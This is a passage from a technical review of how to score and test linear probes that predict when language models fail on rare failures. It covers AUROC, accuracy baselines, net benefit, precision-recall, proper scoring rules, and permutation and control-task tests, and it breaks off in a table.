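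Other evaluations of AI systems use similar rules. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) checks whether decision rules keep their error rate to a promised 5%. It counts the promise as kept only if the whole 95% interval is at or below 5%, as broken if the whole interval is above 5%, and as undetermined otherwise. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) calculated a bound for each of its 16 planned comparisons before the first test call. If the bound didn't exceed a set margin, it reported the comparison as "not evaluable" rather than as a failure. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) prints "not estimable" where the data don't constrain a quantity, and adds the raw count with its interval, such as 0 out of 18 (0% to 18%).

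A report needs a label for unclear results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations help predict a correct answer beyond what the question's difficulty already predicts. The plan set in advance classed one result as unresolved, but the rule for the headline allowed only two labels, so the same result was also labeled "mostly difficulty".

Before concluding that a probe found nothing, one also has to know that the experiment worked. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked theirs with a positive control, an input feature that encodes the outcome and that a working probe must detect. The control would expose mismatched labels or a broken fit. It can't make up for too few failures, though, because such an obvious feature would give a perfect AUROC even with two failures in the data.

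*The Knowing-Saying Gap* includes something close to a positive control. In three models, the probe detected errors planted in the reasoning with an AUROC above 0.98. At the same layer, its AUROC for predicting whether a planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one was near chance, between 0.49 and 0.53. Because the probe detected the errors so well, a technical fault is unlikely to explain the near-chance result. Whether that result shows that the probe found no signal still depends on how many answers the planted errors changed.

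### Difficulty without failure

A model that never fails on a category of questions may still represent how difficult they are. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict how hard students had found the AMC questions and how often the model got them right. They scored both sets of predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order perfectly and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

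| Reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

As the model failed less, its success rate became harder to predict, but the probe could still recover the difficulty for students almost equally well. The model also wrote longer answers to the questions that students had found hard, including many that it solved reliably. If it stopped failing altogether, the right-hand column would become undefined, while nothing in the arithmetic would force the middle one to change. (Some of this difficulty is visible in the wording, since a predictor that used only the words of the question reached 0.74.)

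The probes in *Legible Failures* also work on a model that rarely fails. When the paper kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each name in turn, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B recovered the right word 97.8% of the time. The model gave too few wrong answers to score the probe on them, but its activations clearly held the information the task required.

### Harder inputs, repeated sampling and graded targets

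The most direct way to get more failures is to make the inputs harder. In a later experiment, *Legible Failures* cut the number of pairs from eight to six but replaced the 64 random tokens with 256 tokens that looked like code. Accuracy fell to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 88.7% for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, or about 45 errors each in 400 test trials. The experiment then shifted the activations toward the probe's answer, which corrected 52% of Qwen's errors and 38% of OLMo's, while a random change of the same size corrected 18% and 4%. So the right answer is recoverable in some of both models' failures, at least on the new task. The paper warns that accuracies from the two tasks aren't comparable, and the errors may have different causes.

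A probe for easy inputs can also be trained on failures from harder ones. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes on GSM8K with GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on the harder MATH problems had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.629 for one trained on GSM8K. At high effort the two were about equal, and for the other five model configurations the probe trained on GSM8K did better. Checking which probe works better for a given configuration still requires failures on the easy inputs.

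**Repeated sampling** keeps the same inputs and runs the model several times on each, with some randomness in its choice of words. If a prompt has a 1% chance of failure per attempt, 50 attempts will produce at least one failure about 39% of the time. Those attempts take 50 times as much computation and may be far from independent. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts were flagged, and for one of them about half of the responses were bad.

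Repeated sampling also changes what a probe can predict. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every attempt, because the random choices come later. A probe that reads them can estimate how often the model will fail on that prompt, but not which attempts will fail. (Probes that read activations during the attempt can try to tell the attempts apart, provided that the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.)

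**A graded target** replaces success or failure with the share of attempts that succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated this success rate from 50 attempts per question for the Qwen models and from five for GPT-OSS-20B, which took more compute to run. They fitted a linear regression instead of a logistic one. A question the model gets right 60% of the time and one it always gets right may both count as successes under a majority vote, but the graded target gives them different values.

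The estimated success rate is rough when there are few attempts. For a true success rate of 90%, its standard error is 13 percentage points with five attempts and 4 with 50. Five attempts also allow only six possible values, and as a model improves, more questions tie at five out of five. Ties and noise may explain part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 in the table above, since both would lower the correlation even if the activations carried the same information as before.

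Scores for graded and yes-or-no targets are hard to compare because they are on different scales. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for a correlation, so an AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 are both halfway from chance to perfect. Lugoloobi and colleagues concluded that success or failure was easier to predict than the success rate, partly because many AUROCs were above 0.7 while the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.64, but the different scales make that gap hard to interpret.

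If the model's success rate is 100% on every question, neither the graded target nor the yes-or-no target varies. A researcher could switch to a target that still varies, such as how difficult each question is for students, but the probe would then be predicting student difficulty rather than when the model fails.

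## Choosing a score when failures are rare

When failures are rare, a useless probe and a useful one can have the same accuracy, but other scores can tell them apart.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and fails on 100 of them. A probe sorts the prompts into two groups:

| Group | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Lower risk | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
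| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A prompt in the higher-risk group is 16 times as likely to fail as one in the lower-risk group. But most prompts succeed even in the higher-risk group, so the most accurate prediction for every prompt is still success. That prediction is right for 900 of the 1,000 prompts, which is the majority baseline of 90%. Predicting failure for the higher-risk group would gain 80 right answers and lose 120, so accuracy would fall to 86%.

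The probe's AUROC is 0.83. A random failure is in the higher-risk group 80% of the time, and a random success is in the lower-risk group 86.7% of the time, so the failure gets the higher score in 69.3% of failure-success pairs. Another 28% of pairs are ties, which count half, bringing the total to 83.3%.

Flagging a prompt raises the expected accuracy only if the model is more likely to fail on it than to succeed. When failures are rare, a probe can learn a lot about risk without finding any such prompt. *Why2Speak* makes this argument about its own data, in which the model should intervene at only about 13% of moments. Always predicting silence is 87% accurate, so the paper warns that accuracy can understate what a probe can decode, and it uses AUROC as its main score. If the scores for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on such data can be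 at most about 87.3% accurate, which is barely better than always predicting silence.

### What a false alarm costs

Accuracy treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed failure. Few operators would agree. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compare 32 scores and recommend choosing the cut-off from the costs of the decision. If someone flags every case with a risk of at least 10%, they are accepting up to nine false alarms for each failure they catch. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into the score:

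net benefit = caught failures / N − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t),

where N is the number of prompts and t is the cut-off. For the probe above, a cut-off of 10% gives 0.08 − 0.12 / 9, or about 0.067. Flagging nothing scores 0, and so does flagging everything. At a cut-off of 50%, flagging the same 200 prompts has a net benefit of −0.04, which is the four-point loss of accuracy again.

The probe is therefore useful to anyone who would accept between 1.5 and 39 false alarms for each failure caught. Someone who would accept fewer should flag nothing, and someone who would accept more should check every prompt.

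### Moving the cut-off and weighting the failures

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the probe flag the higher-risk group. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes) rises from 50% to 83%. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because changing the cut-off doesn't change the order of the scores.

Class weighting has much the same effect. With the usual balanced weights, each failure in this example counts nine times as much as each success during fitting. This multiplies the predicted odds of failure by nine, so the predicted risk rises from 40% to 86% in the higher-risk group and from 2.5% to 19% in the lower-risk group. A cut-off of 0.5 then flags the same 200 prompts that a cut-off of 0.1 flagged without weighting.

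In practice the weights can also change the direction the probe finds, so the ranking may shift a little. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to simulated data after balancing the outcomes by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or inventing new rare ones. They found no improvement in ranking, and when 1% of cases had the event, the median AUROC was never higher with balancing than without it. Balancing made the predicted risks far too high, and moving the cut-off instead gave a similar trade-off between missed events and false alarms. Without balancing, the typical model caught 0% of the events at a cut-off of 0.5.

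They didn't test weighting itself, although duplicating rare cases is close to it. Their models also had at most 24 inputs, while a probe may have thousands. The evidence against discarding successes to balance a probe's training data is better. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam examples. For the five best probes, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam examples raised AUROC by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the gain disappeared.

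The mix of outcomes in the training data can also shift the cut-off of a language model that makes the decision itself. *Why2Speak* fine-tuned a model on data in which 13%, 38% or 50% of the examples called for intervention, then tested it on data with the natural 13%. Its macro-F1, a score that depends on the cut-off, was 0.455, 0.372 and 0.357 respectively. AUROC was 0.66 after training on the 50% mix and 0.637 for the original model, a difference well within the margin of error. The model had become more likely to intervene, but no worse at distinguishing cases that called for intervention from those that didn't.

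### AUROC and accuracy side by side

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) studied vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The models were given cards describing two, four, six or eight items and had to choose a set that met limits on cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility. There were 400 problems for each number of items, with the cards shown as images or text. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's answer would be valid.

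An appendix lists AUROC, accuracy and the positive rate for 12 of these probes on two models, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. "Positive" means a correct answer here. Five of the rows, with the majority baseline added:

| Model and input | Items | AUROC | Accuracy | Positive rate | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, text | 4 | 0.873 | 85.0% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| InternVL, text | 6 | 0.621 | 58.8% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
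| InternVL, images | 8 | 0.470 | 73.5% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA, images | 6 | 0.713 | 78.5% | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| LLaVA, images | 8 | 0.596 | 90.3% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

The first probe has the highest AUROC of the 12, but its accuracy beats the baseline by the equivalent of one problem in 400. The probe for LLaVA on six items has an accuracy more than ten points below the baseline, although its AUROC of 0.713 is well above chance. The last probe has the highest accuracy but a weak AUROC of 0.596. With only 19 correct answers, the AUROC of random scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 0.596 could easily be luck.

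AUROC is above 0.5 in 11 of the 12 rows, but accuracy is above the baseline in only three. Dai and colleagues fitted the probes with balanced class weights, which tend to lower accuracy, so accuracy below the baseline doesn't show that a probe found no signal. Only two probes beat the baseline clearly, by 7 or 8 points, and their outcomes were the closest to an even split.

Most of the two-item problems are missing from the probe results because the models almost never got them wrong. The task with two items was to choose both. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and input, all 400 answers were correct, so every example had the same label. An eleventh combination had one failure in 400 answers, too few for five-fold cross-validation.

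The paper reports the remaining group, LLaVA with images, separately. Its AUROC is 0.997 at the best layers, but the group had only four failures. At the input layer, the AUROC is 0.5 and the accuracy is 1%. The prompts presumably all end in the same token, so the probe received the same input for every problem. With balanced weights, a probe that can't tell the outcomes apart gives each a probability of about one half, and this one happened to predict failure every time. A constant guess can therefore score 1% or 99%, depending on which outcome it predicts.

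### Scoring a constant prediction

A constant prediction gets a recognisable score on the alternatives to accuracy. The table compares the probe from the start of this section with a constant prediction of 10% risk. Scores that need a cut-off use 0.1, at which the constant prediction flags every prompt.

| Score | What it measures | Constant prediction | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracy on failures and on successes | 50% | 83% |
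| AUROC | How well the scores rank failures above successes | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that fail | 10% | 40% |
| Recall | Share of failures flagged | 100% | 80% |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over cut-offs, weighted by the recall each one adds | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | Share of failures flagged when 1% of successes are flagged | 1% | 6% |
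| Brier score | Mean squared error of the predicted risk (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Log loss | Mean of −log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome (lower is better) | 0.47 bits | 0.33 bits |

**Balanced accuracy** gives no advantage to always predicting success, but it still depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, this probe flags nothing and scores 50%, the same as the majority-class baseline. Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how many flags are wrong. If 1% of prompts fail and a probe flags 99% of the failures and 5% of the successes, its balanced accuracy is 97%, yet five out of six flags are wrong.

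Half of a balanced accuracy score depends on the rarer outcome, however few cases there are. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* used balanced accuracy over types of robot failure and merged the smallest types until each held at least 5% of the failures. It still left out one benchmark, where the smallest types had only 6 to 16 failures. When a type has six failures, classifying one of them differently changes the accuracy for that type by 17 percentage points.

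**AUROC** measures only the ranking, so it can't tell an operator how many alarms will be false.

### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if the probe still catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of successes. In an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a classifier catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 60%. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its precision drops to 33%, while its accuracy stays at 60%. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting precision against recall at every cut-off when positives are rare. Average precision is a common estimate of the area under that curve.

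A random ranking has an expected area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of positives, so readers need that share to interpret the area. The area also depends on which outcome counts as positive. In the running example, the probe's average precision is 0.34 when failures are the positives (chance level 0.10) and 0.965 when successes are (chance level 0.90). A paper about rare failures should treat failures as the positives and state that choice.

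The choice between AUROC and the precision-recall area should depend on whether mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more, as they do when someone will review only the highest-scoring cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes many researchers' belief that the precision-recall area is simply the better score for rare outcomes. It points out that swapping a failure with the success ranked just above it improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more when the pair is near the top.

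This emphasis on the top of the ranking can favour some groups over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted the ranking to improve one score or the other. Optimising AUROC helped both groups about equally. Optimising the precision-recall area mostly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Their results on real data agreed with the simulation when the groups' rates were far apart but were mixed when the rates were similar. Using this area to choose a probe's layer may therefore favour the layer that works best on the groups where the model fails most often.

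Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUROC. They argue that it was never meant to reflect the harm errors do, and that a rare outcome isn't the same as a harmful one. They object to F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, partly because it ignores correctly cleared cases and changes when the two outcomes swap labels. But they also say that no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is useful.

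### A good ranking and a noisy alarm

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) show that a probe can rank steps well and still be far from a usable alarm. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then used a linear probe to score each step of the failed attempts, counting the last 15 steps before the failure as positives.

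The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 and a precision-recall area of 0.352. Both can be true because few steps come just before a failure. If 3% of steps are positive, a cut-off that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of only 36%.

To turn the scores into an alarm, Mahato and Ren set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of scores on runs with unaltered images. A warning started after two steps in a row above the cut-off and lasted three steps. On those runs, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per run. OpenVLA fails on many unaltered runs too, so some of the warnings may have been justified, but warnings far outnumbered failures.

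Warnings were active for just 2.63% of steps, but the figures imply that an attempt lasted about 380 steps, so even this low rate produced several interruptions per attempt. The number of warnings also depends on the chosen percentile. A stricter cut-off would have produced fewer warnings but missed more failures or caught them later.

The AUROC may overstate how well the probe would do on new attempts. The probe's training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the training labels spanned the last 20 steps instead of 15. When the image was shifted instead of covered, the same probe's AUROC was 0.689 and its precision-recall area was 0.062.

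False alarms waste time. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that they can also lead to alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore true alarms.

**Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate** is closer to what an operator needs, because it measures the probe only at cut-offs strict enough to use. Tyagi and Heimersheim report it at a 1% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC. In the running example, a 1% rate allows nine false alarms across the 900 successes. The probe can't rank prompts within its higher-risk group, so it would catch only about six failures at that rate. Its recall would be about 6%, even though its AUROC is 0.83.

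A false-positive rate of 1% may still be too high. If one step in 1,000 is a failure and the probe catches half the failures, about 95% of its alarms will be false. The score is also unstable on small test sets, because with 100 successes, the one or two with the highest scores determine the cut-off.

### Scoring the predicted risks

The Brier score and log loss are computed directly from the predicted probabilities, without a cut-off. Both are strictly proper scores, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues show that accuracy lacks this property at any cut-off other than 0.5, so worse probabilities can have a better expected accuracy.

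When failures are rare, even a constant prediction gets a small Brier score. Always predicting a 10% risk scores 0.090, so the probe's score of 0.0675 should be reported alongside that figure. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's score to the constant prediction's, here 1 − 0.0675/0.090 = 0.25. The probe's Brier score is therefore 25% lower than the constant prediction's, and its log loss is 30% lower. As with the majority baseline, the constant should be the failure rate in the training data.

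The Brier score and log loss penalize badly calibrated risks even when the ranking is good. With balanced class weights, the example probe predicts risks of 86% and 19% instead of 40% and 2.5%. Its AUROC is still 0.83, but its Brier score rises to 0.130, which is worse than the constant prediction's. Anyone who fits a probe with class weights should correct its risks before reporting either score. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this for their balanced models by refitting only the constant term on the original data, which brought the average predicted risk back close to the observed event rate.

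Of the two scores, log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a probe assigns a risk of 0.1% to a prompt and the model then fails on it, the log loss for that prompt is about 10 bits, as much as the constant prediction's total over 21 average prompts. When the test set contains few failures, one such mistake can dominate the result.

### From the claim to the score

| Claim | Score to report |
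|---|---|
| The activations contain information about which prompts fail | AUROC, with the number of failures and its confidence interval |
| The probe predicts the outcome more accurately than guessing | Accuracy next to the majority baseline, with the cut-off and any class weights |
| The probe recognises both outcomes | Accuracy on failures and on successes, then their average |
| The predicted risks are trustworthy | Brier score or log loss next to the constant prediction, and a plot of predicted against observed risk |
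| The probe can choose which cases a person should review | Precision among as many top cases as the person can review, next to the failure rate |
| The probe can serve as an alarm | Recall, precision and false alarms per run at a cut-off fixed on separate data, with a realistic failure rate |
| Using the probe is worth its cost | Net benefit, compared with flagging nothing and flagging everything |

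## Testing the probe on shuffled labels

A probe can score above chance by luck, or because a researcher tried many versions and kept the best. Shuffling the labels shows how high the same procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The researcher keeps the activations unchanged, randomly reassigns the success and failure labels among the examples, and trains and tests the probe again.

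### Why a linear probe can fit any labels

A straight line can separate three points in a plane however someone labels them, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With four points, no three of them on one line, a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

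The general count depends on the number of examples, n, and the number of values the probe can adjust, d, which is one per activation plus the constant b. If the points have no special alignment, the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

C(n, d) = 2 × [the sum of (n − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1].

For four points in a plane, d is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one adjustable value, so C(n, d − 1) of the old labellings allow both labels, and C(n + 1, d) = C(n,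 d) + C(n, d − 1).

When n is no larger than d, the formula gives all 2ⁿ labellings. When n is twice d, it gives half of them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credited the count to earlier authors and concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random examples per weight. For a probe on 8,192 activations, the halfway point is 16,386 examples. The probe can fit nearly every labelling with 5% fewer examples than that, but almost none with 5% more.

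Cover also considered what such a fit implies for a new example. With fewer examples than adjustable values, some boundary that fits the training data perfectly classifies the new example as a failure and another classifies it as a success, so the training data alone can't determine which is right. In practice, it helps that examples of one kind tend to cluster and that training tends to put the boundary midway between the groups, but Cover left out both of these factors.

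### A probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, worked far inside this range. He gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 100 requests with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of language models judged that Llama had answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. The probe had to predict these 42 cases from 8,192 activations at the last token of the prompt. (A clarifying question isn't a failure, but the statistical problem is the same.)

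Jalal-Kamali measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty on large weights by a second cross-validation inside each training set, so he never tuned a probe on the data used to score it. For each layer he probed, he then repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. With the real labels, balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.866 in the later layers. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores.

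That gives a p-value of about 0.005 for each of those layers, but he had probed 20 layers, every fourth one in an 80-layer model. The cautious Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which turns 0.005 into 0.1. With 200 shuffles per layer, even the strongest signal would have failed that correction. The result is still hardly in doubt, because random guesses on classes of 42 and 58 examples would have a balanced accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and 0.866 is about seven standard deviations above 0.5.

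If a probe scores higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, the activations carry information about the label, but the test doesn't show where that information comes from. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had not written any of the replies, and that probe reached 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model's activations will reflect that. The large model's probe was about 14 points better, though some of that margin may come from the large model representing the same prompt in more detail.

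### The permutation test, step by step

1. Run the whole pipeline with the real labels and record the score.
2. Permute the labels at random across the examples, leaving the activations in place.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline, including the choice of layer, penalty and cut-off, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one, and call the count k. The p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + N).

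If the activations carry no information about the labels, the real score comes from the same distribution as the N shuffled scores. It is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it ranks first with probability 1 / (N + 1), which is also the smallest possible p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and a proof, and shows that adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the permutations.

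Many researchers use k / N instead. Phipson and Smyth's *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, k / N is 0.05 or less whenever the real score ranks first or second out of 21, which happens by luck 9.5% of the time. The error does most harm when someone runs many tests. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, k / N will be zero for about 30 of them, and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero. A similar problem arises when a researcher probes many layers, token positions and outcomes.

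*Why2Speak* averages over five shuffles, which is enough to show roughly where the shuffled scores lie but can't produce a p-value below 1/6. Getting to 0.001 takes 999 shuffles, which is often practical because the language model doesn't have to run again. In a very small dataset, the number of possible shuffles also limits the p-value. If 30 examples include two failures, the labels can be arranged in only 435 ways, so no number of shuffles can justify a p-value below about 0.002.

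A tiny p-value also doesn't mean the probe is good. With enough data, even a useless half-point improvement in accuracy will exceed the result from every shuffle. Judging the size of the improvement requires a confidence interval.

### Shuffling whole tasks instead of single attempts

The test assumes that the examples are interchangeable if the activations carry no information. Repeated attempts at one task usually break this assumption. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and tends either to solve a task nearly every time or to fail it nearly every time. The real labels then come in blocks of ten, which shuffling them one by one breaks up. If a useless probe gives similar outputs for all attempts at a task, the effective sample size is about 100 rather than 1,000. The probe's score on the real labels therefore varies more than its scores on shuffled labels, and the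 test produces small p-values too often.

The remedy is to swap whole blocks of labels, so that one task receives all ten labels of another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for networks that track something along a sequence, such as nested brackets. It moves all of each sequence's labels to another sequence, keeping every label at its original position. Shuffled probes tend to score at whatever baseline the shuffle preserves, which here is the accuracy of guessing from position alone. On the bracket task that baseline is 24.23%. The shuffled probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

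### What a shuffled probe scores when failures are rare

Shuffled-label accuracy is easy to interpret when the classes are balanced. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on 13 models to sort the evidence given to each model into three classes. The probes are 69% to 91% accurate with real labels and average 33.2% with shuffled labels, about the one in three that guessing would give.

Someone used to such results might expect a shuffled failure probe to be about 50% accurate. When failures are rare, it usually scores far higher. Suppose the probe flags a share q of the test prompts without regard to the outcome. Its expected accuracy is

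q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

With a failure rate of 3%, this gives:

| Share of prompts flagged | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 96.1% |
| 3% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

The first row is a probe that never predicts failure, so its accuracy equals the majority baseline. The third row is a probe that guesses failure as often as failures occur, so the formula becomes p² + (1 − p)². A shuffled probe fitted without class weights typically has an accuracy between these two values. A shuffled accuracy of 95% therefore doesn't indicate that test labels have leaked into training. Class weights can make the accuracy much lower, because they make the probe flag more prompts.

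AUROC on shuffled labels should average about 0.5 at any failure rate. With 30 failures and 970 successes, the standard deviation across shuffles is about 0.05, and one shuffle in 20 will exceed 0.59 by chance.

A probe can be more accurate on the real labels than on any shuffled set and still be less accurate than the majority baseline. For example, if the 51 tornadoes had been assigned at random among Finley's 2,803 forecasts, about two of his 100 tornado forecasts would have been correct, and his overall accuracy would have been about 94.7%. His actual accuracy was 96.6%, far higher than luck would explain but lower than the 98.2% he would have scored by never forecasting a tornado.

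A probe that ranks failures well can also fail this test. The earlier probe that ranked the failures perfectly but flagged nothing was 97% accurate. Any shuffled probe that flags nothing is also 97% accurate, and these ties count against the real probe, so the p-value may be close to 1. When failures are rare, the permutation test works better with AUROC than with accuracy.

An average AUROC well above 0.5 over many shuffles points to a fault, such as rows that appear in both the training and test data. But an average near 0.5 doesn't prove that the data are clean. If attempts at the same task are in both sets, a probe trained on the real labels can score higher by recognising the task. Shuffling labels across individual attempts removes this shortcut, so it doesn't raise the shuffled scores.

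### Choosing the layer inside the loop

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to judge whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles, giving 200 test statements per style. For each of four models and each style, they tested every second layer and reported the layer with the highest test AUROC.

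As a check, they shuffled the training labels and trained the probes again:

| Labels | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Average over all layers | 0.488 |
| Shuffled | Best layer, averaged over the four models | 0.539 to 0.578, depending on the style |
| Shuffled | Best layer, highest single case | 0.622 |
| Real | Best layer | 0.71 to 0.77 |

The main text cites the shuffled probes' average AUROC of 0.488 as evidence that the probes fall to chance without real labels. But this compares an average with the real probes' scores at their best layer. Random scores on 100 correct and 100 incorrect statements have an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 15 independent layers would average about 0.57, close to what the shuffled probes got at their best layer. The real probes still score clearly higher, so the paper's conclusion holds. However, a probe with an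 AUROC of 0.60 at its best layer would have looked 11 points better than the shuffled average while scoring below the best shuffled result.

Two methods make the comparison fair. *Why2Speak* uses the first, choosing the layer using only the training data so that the choice doesn't inflate the test score. Each shuffled run should still repeat the choice, since the chosen layer depends on the labels. The second method is to choose the layer on the test data in both the real run and every shuffled run, then compare the best real layer's score with the best shuffled layers' scores. This makes the p-value fair, but the reported AUROC is still too high. The same applies to any other choice based on the scores, such as the token position or the definition of failure.

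Mishra and colleagues shuffled only the training labels and tested on the real ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same and scores its probes by balanced accuracy. The average score over many shuffles should still be close to chance, but the score from a single shuffle can be far from it. If failures and successes differ along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, a probe trained on shuffled labels may learn that direction by accident. It will then rank the failures very well or very badly, depending on which way it points.

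### Shuffling within each category

An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between a prompt's activations and its outcome, but it also evens out the failure rates of the categories. In the earlier example, where the model failed on 2% of prompts in category A, 40% in B and 90% in C, an ordinary shuffle gives each category a failure rate of about 31%. A probe that detects only the category has an AUROC of 0.91 on the real labels. This would be higher than the AUROC on every shuffle, and the tiny p-value would be evidence only that the probe can distinguish A, B and C.

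To test for anything more, a researcher can shuffle the labels separately inside each category. A then keeps its 10 failures, B its 120 and C its 180, but which prompts fail is random. A shuffled probe can still learn the categories, so its AUROC can be as high as about 0.91, and this too is no sign of leakage. A real probe that knew only the category would land among the shuffled scores. If the real AUROC were 0.94 and no shuffle got past 0.91, the probe would have to be picking up differences between prompts in the same category. (Those could still be differences in difficulty, which takes a separate test.)

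*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies this to the vectors that Pythia-160M, a small open language model, stores for its tokens. The probes predict a token's category of meaning in WordNet, a database of English words. Common and rare words may have different vectors regardless of meaning, so the paper shuffles labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length, type of character and a few other properties. It uses 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper treats the result as a check for confounding.

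Finer categories make the test stricter but leave fewer labels that shuffling can change. If the model never fails in a category, every shuffle leaves that category's labels unchanged. If every prompt has its own category, all the shuffled labellings are identical to the real one and the p-value is always 1.

### Control tasks

The control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) resemble shuffled labels but instead measure how well a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might count as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the random tags in about the same proportions as the real ones.

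In a shuffle, each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, so nothing the probe learns in training helps with new sentences. In a control task, every occurrence of a word gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed on new sentences by identifying the word and remembering its label. The highest possible accuracy on the control task is roughly the share of test words that also occurred in training. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

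| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
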